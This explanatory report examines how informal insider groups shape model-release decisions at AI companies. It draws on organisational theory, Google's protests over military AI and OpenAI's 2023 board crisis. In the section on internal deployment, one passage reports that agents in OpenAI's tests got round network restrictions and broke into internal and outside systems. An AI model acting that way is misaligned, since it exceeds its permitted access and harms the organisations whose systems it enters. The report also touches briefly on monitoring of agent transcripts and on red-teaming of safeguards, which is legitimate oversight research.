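# Concentration of power in informal insider groups within AI companies

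## Formal authority, real authority and how a model reaches the public

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Their organisation charts have a board of directors at the top, a chief executive below it and, at some companies, a safety committee. The charts show who has the formal authority to decide whether to release a new model to the public, but they are a less reliable guide to who actually decides. In a number of known cases, a few people had made the decision among themselves before it reached the body with formal authority.

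Such a set of people is an informal insider group. No rule fixes its membership, and a person belongs as long as the others keep asking for their opinion. No document sets out its powers, and its decisions leave little record because the members reach them in calls, chats and corridor conversations without taking minutes. For example, a chief executive and three old colleagues are an informal insider group if they agree on a launch date over dinner a week before a board committee meets. The committee is not one if it has a written charter, however small and secretive it may be. Many real cases lie in between, because the same people can sit on the committee and attend the dinner.

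Such a group can form without anyone planning it. In an early 2026 podcast interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "a certain randomness" in how a few people come to lead companies that grow so fast. He said power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

Market power is a firm's power over people outside it, while an informal insider group has power over decisions inside the firm. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how a firm can exercise "private governance" when its terms of service and technical standards work like rules for people who can neither negotiate them nor easily go elsewhere. An insider group may be the one choosing those terms, but it can also exist in a start-up with no market power, and a dominant firm can make decisions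 through its formal procedures instead. The harder it is for customers to leave, the more it matters if a few people chose the terms without board review.

### From training to release

A release decision is a decision to make a model or feature available outside the company, limit access to it, or withhold it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions and calls for companies to record the earlier ones "that made it inevitable".

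The company must first decide to train the model. A large training run ties up expensive computing power, so the most senior people have the right to approve or stop it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, counts such runs among the "go/no-go" decisions. Humans still make these decisions: chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the "responsible scaling officers" who oversee a company's safety policy. The more junior researchers who run the training know more about the model, because they choose the data and the practice tasks and are the first to see what it has learned to do.

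Next, often well before any outsider sees the model, the company's own staff begin to use it, which is called internal deployment. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) worry most about models being used internally for privileged tasks, such as doing AI research, making training data and evaluating other models. They cite Anthropic's statement that staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development. The same executives can stop internal use, but outsiders generally cannot. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no external accountability at this stage.

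The engineers who work with the model every day know the most about it, but even they see a shrinking part of what it does. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of the work. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of such work a week, and people read about 50 of them. A company can also have information without anyone there understanding what it means. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and another company's. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July, according to a United Nations panel's brief cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues.

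Testing overlaps with internal use. Evaluation teams, sometimes with outside help, measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. Testers can therefore know a good deal, but they can rarely stop anything, because outside evaluators can only look and warn, and internal ones depend on someone senior to act on their reports.

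In the safety review, staff condense the test results into a recommendation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the risk evaluation should inform the decision, and the company should justify going ahead, for instance with a "safety case", an argument showing that the system is safe enough to deploy. The reviewers can normally only advise. The chief executive decides, and in some companies a board committee can hold a model back. These decision-makers work from the reviewers' summary. Besides approving or rejecting a release, they can release the model gradually, admit only selected users, or keep it on the company's own servers.

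The public learns about a model quickly after its release. A company can respond to a problem by switching off a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

At each step before a model reaches the public, people near the top of the company have the right to stop it, while people near the bottom have the information. Someone who runs the research and whose advice the chief executive listens to connects the two, and is a natural member of an informal insider group.

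### Aghion and Tirole's model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but a sensible one will refrain if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

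Their model has a principal with formal authority and an agent without it. One of their examples is a board and its management, so here the board is the principal and the insiders are the agent. There are several possible projects, which all look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither side wants to choose blindly. Both sides study the projects. The board learns what they are worth with probability E and the insiders with probability e, and a higher probability takes more effort. If the board learns, it picks its own favourite, which is worth B to it. If only the insiders learn, they recommend their favourite and the board approves it, because it might pick something worse on its own. If neither side learns anything, no project is chosen and the payoff is zero.

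So the insiders decide with probability (1 − E)e. Their favourite is worth αB to the board on average, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the two sides' preferences agree. The board's expected payoff, before the cost of its own monitoring, is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

But e depends on E. Insiders study the options because they hope to get their way, and a well-informed board makes that less likely. They work until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit, which is proportional to 1 − E. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.6 and e = 1.125(1 − E). Nobody has measured these numbers at any company.

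| Board informed (E) | Insiders informed (e) | Insiders decide | Board's payoff before monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.99 | 87% | 0.643B |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 72% | 0.632B |
| 0.26 | 0.83 | 62% | 0.630B |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 41% | 0.643B |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 28% | 0.669B |

When a board raises E from 0.2 to 0.5, the insiders' effort drops from 0.9 to about 0.56, and the board's payoff rises from 0.632B to only about 0.669B. If their effort had stayed at 0.9, the payoff would have reached 0.77B. The drop in effort therefore removes nearly three-quarters of the potential gain, and the board must still cover its monitoring costs from what is left. The board gains control, since the insiders now decide 28% of the time, down from 72%, but the chance that neither side knows enough to act rises from 8% to 22%.

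A partial effort can leave a board worse off than no effort. With these numbers, a board loses by moving from 0.12 to 0.26, and it has to reach about 0.40 to be as well off as it was at 0.12.

How much this matters depends on α. If α is 0.4, the move from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the payoff from 0.488B to about 0.613B, more than three times the gain in the first case. A board should therefore watch its insiders closely if it has reason to distrust them, but may do nearly as well to leave them alone if it mostly agrees with them.

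Aghion and Tirole assume that the insiders' favourite is, on average, better than doing nothing, so it makes sense to rubber-stamp it. That assumption may not hold for a release that could do grave harm. The discouraging effect of closer monitoring concerns initiative, the search for good options nobody has yet identified. When both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring makes people behave better. The same presumably goes for skipping a test that company policy requires.

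The model also helps explain why insiders keep information from the board. Briefing the board makes it more likely that the board will choose for itself. That benefits insiders only if the board's preferred option is good enough for them, which in the model means that agreement, as they see it, exceeds e. If agreement is also 0.6 for them, they do better to keep quiet when the board's E is 0.2 and their own e is 0.9, but to talk when E is 0.5 and e is about 0.56. Close monitoring can therefore encourage insiders to share information, a benefit that the table leaves out.

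Several conditions shift real authority to subordinates even when formal authority stays where it was. A superior with too many subordinates cannot study each proposal. An urgent decision leaves no time for investigation, so the superior is more likely to approve a proposal with little or no review. Part-time directors of a company that releases a new model every few months face both conditions. They can let management act and step in afterwards, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. But stepping in has drawbacks that can be severe, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. Where dual-class shares give a founder more votes than their stake would otherwise carry, the board's threat to step in may not be credible at all.

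### Hidden elites and the drift to oligarchy

Aghion and Tirole treat the insiders as a single person and do not ask how such a group forms or why it is so hard to dislodge. Jo Freeman's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) examines both questions in groups in the American women's liberation movement that had renounced leaders and rules on principle. Freeman first published the essay in the magazine *The Second Wave* under the name Joreen.

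Freeman's argument starts from the claim that no group is structureless. People who work together develop habits about who listens to whom, and if they write no rules, those habits are the only rules. Colleagues who are also friends talk outside meetings, share an outlook, and consult one another before a decision. They become an elite without conspiring to. Newcomers get in by finding a sponsor. Everyone else has to guess how the group reaches its decisions and cannot remove the people who make them, because, as Freeman wrote, "their power was not given to them; it cannot be taken away."

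Freeman's argument about structureless groups needs adjusting for AI companies, which have formal structures. Freeman accepts that formal rules usually don't remove the informal structure, but says they keep it from having full control and give other people a way to challenge it. In an organisation with rules, two or more circles of friends will usually compete for the official posts, which Freeman thinks is often the healthiest situation. On this view, a company is worrying if it has a single circle, perhaps founders who hired their friends, and official bodies that the circle can ignore.

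Freeman offers seven remedies. The group should delegate specific tasks to specific people by a democratic procedure, and those people should answer to whoever selected them. It should spread authority among as many people as is reasonable, rotate tasks (though not so quickly that nobody learns the job), and assign them by ability and interest. It should share information with everyone as often as possible and give members equal access to the resources they need. A company can adopt some of these remedies without becoming a democracy, and written delegation, accountability and information sharing carry over fairly well. Rotation is harder where only a handful of people know how to do the work, and equal access to resources conflicts with security, since model weights would be easy to steal if every employee could copy them.

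The sociologist Robert Michels is gloomier in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his study of socialist parties and trade unions before the First World War. He argues that structure itself produces the elite. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes the well-known summary of this view, "Who says organization says oligarchy". Michels describes Italian farm workers' leagues that at first required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, who could not open negotiations without written authority signed by every member. As organisations grew, the work came to require skill and special knowledge, and such controls fell away. Committees took over the important questions and discussed them behind closed doors. The members received summary reports, and their control became "purely fictitious".

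Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the claim on the internal records of 683 wikis that had grown large and complex, and found quantitative evidence for it. Companies, unlike wikis and socialist parties, do not promise their members a say, but the mechanism by which people with formal authority come to depend on those with expertise still applies.

Freeman and Michels disagree about the value of written rules. Freeman would expect a new safety committee to make insiders more answerable, while Michels would expect the committee to soon depend on the staff who brief it. Both may be right in part, because a rule can settle who may remove whom without giving people the knowledge to use that right well.

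### Exit and voice

Staff outside the inner circle also have some leverage. Members of an organisation that is going wrong can leave, as a customer changes brands, or stay and try to change things. The economist Albert Hirschman (1974) calls these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a paper that revisits his 1970 book. *Taking Voice Seriously* notes that economists had tended to overlook voice and political scientists exit, though a union member who dislikes the leadership can also leave the union.

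Few people can do frontier research, and rivals are keen to hire them, so researchers can leave easily and their departure hurts the company. A petition therefore carries more weight when everyone who signed it could soon be working elsewhere. Staff who would forfeit shares by leaving have a financial reason to stay, but they may still speak up. Hirschman argues that voice becomes relatively more attractive when leaving is harder.

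Hirschman also argues that people are more willing to speak up when the public interest is at stake. Everyone is tempted to leave the complaining to somebody else, because it takes time and carries risk, but in these cases some people come to find the effort rewarding in itself. Customers quietly stop buying a food that tastes worse, but they protest if it endangers their health. American shareholders had long sold their stock if they disliked the management, but when the issue was pollution or racial discrimination, some large universities kept theirs and used their influence. This reasoning suggests that AI staff would protest about weapons or safety sooner than about an ordinary bad product. Management can also learn what is wrong from a protest, but not from a silent resignation.

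This leverage has limits. Staff can object only to what they know about, and they have to act together. When critics leave, those who remain are likely to be more agreeable. The threat to leave also depends on staff being hard to replace. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, so that threat may be weaker than it was a few years ago.

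### When a small group is the right one

There is a good case for letting a few people decide. They are quick, and in a fast market every week of delay is a disadvantage. They may be the only ones who understand the evidence. They can keep a secret, which matters because details of a model's safeguards could help competitors, attackers or, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend). A few people can also be held responsible for the result, whereas a large committee spreads the blame so widely that nobody is. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have an identifiable owner, not a "committee, function, or title".

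Freeman criticized hidden elites but thought that small informal groups could work well under four conditions. The task must be narrow and specific. The group must be small and its members similar, with about five people, or 10 to 15 if they form overlapping subgroups. They must communicate constantly. More than one person must be able to do each job, so that nobody is indispensable. A team preparing a model launch can meet the first three conditions but will usually fail the last, because one or two people may hold knowledge that nobody else can check. Similarity also has a drawback, because it helps the group work quickly but leaves it unrepresentative of the varied people whom the release affects.

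Release decisions need further conditions. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch should be able to challenge it beforehand, and the company should record the outcome. The amount of checking should also depend on whether the company can undo the decision. A small group that opens a model to a few hundred users and can withdraw access the same evening needs much less checking than one about to publish the weights, which cannot be recalled.

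Most of this supports having a small group, but not an informal one. A group can be fast and expert with a written list of members, and clear responsibility requires one. A company can also keep records and still protect its secrets by restricting access; Rosenbacke and colleagues would let it classify a record's contents as long as it admits that the record exists. Informality does have advantages, because people speak more freely when nobody is taking minutes and no one can write rules in advance for every emergency. But these seem to be better reasons for leaving conversations unrecorded than for leaving decisions unrecorded.

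### What outsiders can know

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that information about what happens inside these companies before a release becomes public only when they choose to disclose it. The exceptions are leaks and lawsuits, and most of the known cases of insider decision-making come from these. Each kind of evidence has its own slant. Witnesses in court speak under oath, but they are often parties to the dispute. Leakers choose what to reveal. Companies' own accounts tend to describe how the procedure was meant to work.

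The bigger difficulty is that cases come to light through lawsuits and leaks, which happen when people have fallen out. If four insiders decide something and everyone is content, the public doesn't hear about it, nor does it hear when a committee quietly turns a model down. The known cases can therefore show how such groups work but not how common they are, and they probably make company life look more quarrelsome than it is.

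Even full access would not fully show who holds real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring it by how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they note that subordinates drop proposals they expect to lose. A board that never overrules anyone may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or it may be so formidable that nobody brings it a weak one. A company could help outsiders tell these cases apart by publishing how many of its decisions changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this the most informative figure about control.

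## Google's staff protests and its pledge on military AI, 2018 to 2026

Google has the longest public record of staff trying to overturn management's decisions about AI. In 2018 staff protests led the company to get out of a Pentagon contract and pledge in writing not to build weapons. By the spring of 2026 Google had dropped the pledge and agreed to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks, despite objections from some of the people who had built the models.

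### Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone video, a job that would otherwise take analysts many hours. Google joined that September through another contractor and supplied machine-learning software and engineering help. Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Emails later leaked to the press suggest the sales team expected it to lead to much more.

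Few people at Google knew about the work. The leaked emails show a small circle in the cloud business discussing how to present it. In one, Fei-Fei Li, the unit's chief AI scientist, urged colleagues not to mention AI in any publicity. Google did not announce the project, and most staff found out in early 2018, when colleagues who had come across it wrote about it on internal forums and the news site Gizmodo published the story that March.

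Objections spread quickly because staff could post to large mailing lists and an internal social network. About 4,000 people signed a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty signed. That June, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in the cloud business had refused to build an "air gap", the isolation from the public internet that the military requires for secret work. Their refusal was a more direct threat than the petition because Google could not compete for secret work without an air gap.

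Management first defended the project as non-offensive and then gave in. At the start of June 2018, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. It lapsed in March 2019, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work. A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. He added that Google would keep working with militaries in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018, Google cited the Principles when it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, though it also admitted lacking some required security certifications.

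The staff had won the promise but had no control over it, because management wrote and interpreted the Principles and could revise them without asking anyone.

### The advisory council of 2019

In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced a council of eight outsiders to advise on how the company applied the Principles. The council could not block a project. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 staff signed a petition to remove James over her statements on transgender rights, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

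Keeping the council would have meant more bad press and a continuing quarrel with a couple of thousand employees, while dropping it did little more than embarrass management. The episode shows that protest had become troublesome enough for management to want to end it quickly, but it is weak evidence that staff could force a concession that management would have found hard to make. The outcome was also awkward for the protesters, because even a feeble council would have given outsiders a regular look at how Google applied its Principles, and without it the reviewing stayed in-house.

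### Who approved Bard

Google's in-house review came under pressure after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company hurried to build a rival chatbot, Bard, and opened it to the public in March 2023. The next month Bloomberg, citing internal documents and current and former employees, reported that members of the review team had judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg's sources said the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Sources told The New York Times that Gennai had edited the assessment, removed the recommendation against a launch and played down the risks.

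Gennai disputed this. Gennai told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that the edits had corrected mistaken assumptions and listed further risks. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not one person's. By this account, the analysis went to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

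If that is right, the final decision was made by those leaders, whom Google did not name. They may have been a standing committee or just the people whose agreement a launch needed at the time. Either way, the reviewers could only advise, and the accounts conflict on whether their advice reached the leaders unchanged. If the edits softened it, Gennai had a good deal of real authority over the launch.

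### Dismissals and the end of the pledge

By then staff were finding it harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had learned from the affair and shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

The next big dispute was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google has said that the contract is not for highly sensitive or classified military work. In April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and the company dismissed about 50 people. Google said that all of them had taken part in disruption, while the organisers said that some were bystanders. Pichai then told all staff in a memo, quoted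 in Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, that Google "is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The contract continued. The employees who left over Maven in 2018 had resigned, so the dismissals were a considerable change in the risk protesters faced.

In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

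Google didn't say who made the decision. Hassabis and Manyika defended it in public but may not have made it. Pichai had published the original Principles and presumably had to approve the revision. Hassabis's defense of it is striking because, when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes.

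### The classified contract of 2026

Google had meanwhile returned to defence work in stages. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, and in December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform running on Gemini to all its personnel. At first the Pentagon used Gemini only on unclassified systems. In early 2026 it was negotiating with Google over using Gemini on classified networks, where an air gap would prevent Google from seeing what anyone did with its models.

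In February about 800 Google employees and some 100 from OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Over 100 DeepMind employees separately demanded that nobody use the laboratory's research or models for weapons development or autonomous targeting. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, tried for several months to persuade the company from within, and resigned when the campaign failed. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the campaign began by opposing the sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, after its officers had killed at least two people in January, and soon widened to the military deal. In another version of the essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes wanting the laboratory to keep its existing commitment against supporting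 killer robots.

The largest protest came on 27 April 2026, when more than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They warned him that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

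The deal allows "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, it states that the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons, without suitable human control. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that the government could still do anything lawful, and that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that got in its way. Turner wrote at the time that Google had accepted that it would have no veto over how the system was used.

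A DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously, told Beatrice Nolan that management had never clearly informed staff about the negotiations or the contract, and that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Walker defended the deal in response to the protest. Staff were also told in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures. Alphabet now employs around 190,000 people, so the share of staff who signed was roughly a tenth of the share who had signed over Maven. A third of the early signatories had asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

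The letters led to no known change in the contract. A formal procedure may have achieved more. In February Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. The company cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Someone inside Google could apparently still stop a project that was plainly a weapon, although the company was willing to supply a general-purpose model that the customer might use for weapons.

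Some employees then resigned, but the American and Israeli contracts remained in place. One Google director left in June, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned over the contracts and urged colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

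### The union drive at DeepMind

Staff in DeepMind's London office tried a slower method, unionising. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, on behalf of around 1,000 people (Fortune, 2026). The Communication Workers Union said they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). Two weeks later Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). In November it let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. This was not much of a concession to protest, because a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*,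 2026).

At the start of December, the vote on recognition had not yet taken place. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the office had grown to 1,200 people and that the organisers wanted a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Management said a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday. British law gives this some support. If a union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but bargaining over anything else needs the employer's agreement. A yes vote would therefore give staff an organisation that management cannot easily ignore or dissolve, but no legal say over military contracts.

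The drive's supporters have had one success, on a separate issue, the non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's contracts. When Liguori resigned, she published her employment contract, which barred DeepMind researchers from disparaging the company for life. In early November staff were complaining publicly about the clause, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new employees' contracts, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports. By December, Steinhorn writes, the company was looking to amend the old contracts too. A looser clause would also let outsiders learn more about decisions inside DeepMind.

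### Why protest stopped working

One explanation for the decline is the labour market. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and further layoffs followed across the industry. People who fear for their jobs are less willing to sign a petition, and Laura Nolan thinks layoffs have weakened staff and made organising harder. The other explanation is that management came to want defence work and would have resisted staff in any labour market.

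The second explanation fits the dates better. Google took on the Nimbus contract in 2021, when technology companies were competing fiercely for engineers, and won its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract a month before the layoffs of January 2023. It had begun to treat activist employees more harshly by November 2019, when it fired four of them for what it said were breaches of data-security rules.

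The labour-market explanation also fits DeepMind poorly. In early 2025, a venture capitalist argued in Brookings' *Researchers United* that AI researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history because so few people can do their job. DeepMind's researchers fit that description. According to Steinhorn, the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and worries a good deal about losing people. If scarcity were enough to give researchers power, their objections should have stopped or at least delayed the classified deal.

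The labour market probably explains part of the fall in numbers. In July 2026 some 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That was more than four times as many as had signed the letter on classified work by May. Staff can evidently still organise on a large scale, at least with a union's help, but more of them will do so to protect their jobs than to protest against the Pentagon's use of Gemini.

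It is less clear why management changed its view. Hassabis and Manyika gave a reason of principle, and they may well believe it. But refusing had also become much riskier. Maven was worth a few million dollars a year, and Google could drop it without angering anyone very important. In 2026 a refusal would have put far larger contracts at risk, and the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for holding out. Google gave way to its staff over a small contract, a council that had never met and a clause in its employment contracts, and it could do without all three.

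## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff won almost everything they asked for. Unlike Google's protesters, they had sided with their chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board of directors. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

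### The board's formal authority

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Building AGI required more computing power than donations could pay for, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money. The company capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round.

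OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company and had no duty to make money for its investors. OpenAI (2019) said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the mission first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

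Only OpenAI's directors could remove a director, by majority vote, whereas shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out its directors. *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, described the board as "answerable only to itself". The board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three did not, and held no equity. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. A majority was four votes, so these three could dismiss the chief executive if one of the employee directors joined them.

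### Musk's bid for control in 2017

The founders had fought over control of OpenAI once before. Much of what the public knows about that fight, and about Altman's dismissal, comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but most of them had an interest in the outcome or a reputation to defend.

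In August and September 2017, the four founders spent weeks discussing how to raise money. The options included a for-profit company, a majority stake for Musk, and a takeover by his car company, Tesla, according to trial reports by KEYT and others. Altman testified that Musk insisted on complete control of the new company. Musk said he would need it only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman recalled that when the others asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Musk's explanation that he was OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his share should reflect that.

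Musk's co-founders refused, and he left the board in February 2018. Altman told the court that they had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", as quoted in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Shivon Zilis took part in many of these talks as an informal insider, without being a founder or a director. She advised OpenAI unpaid for about ten hours a week and also worked for Musk. She passed on to Musk what the other founders told her, and they relied on her to relay their views to him once relations were strained, according to court records cited by The Washington Post.

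In a text message of 16 February 2018, Zilis asked Musk whether to "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or to pull away. She testified that Musk preferred that she stay close. Altman later invited her onto the board, where she served from 2020 to 2023. In July 2022, she told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins, which a news outlet was about to report. The board let her stay.

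*How Shivon Zilis Operated as Elon Musk's OpenAI Insider* reports that OpenAI's lawyers portrayed Zilis as a covert liaison. Zilis said she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was a director. The text message is good evidence of a channel between them in 2018, but it doesn't show what she told him after 2020.

### What the directors knew

The board could dismiss Altman, but it relied on him and his executives for the information it needed to decide whether to do so. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Zilis's testimony that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 "without any semblance of board communication" and that the board "voiced extreme concern". Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview, not under oath, that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview,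 so management may not have thought it important enough to report. But Toner also testified, in a video deposition, that she "was used to the board not being informed about things". Local News Matters (2026) quotes her saying that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information" about safety risks.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner said the board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time. She also learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. This release was one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

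Another dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, Murati answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she then made sure the model went through the review anyway.

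The witnesses disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the review. According to Local News Matters, Toner said in her deposition that OpenAI released the model without it and that Altman told the directors no review was needed. Murati's account is probably more reliable because she was closer to the matter. If she is right, the review took place because one executive happened to check, and at least one director still believed years later that it had not. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, said that a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right.

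### Sutskever's memo

The outside directors' fullest source was a 52-page memo by Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn questioning in October 2025, shows that the memo came out of private talks with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, one or all of whom asked him for screenshots to back up what he said. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to those three directors. He kept it from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

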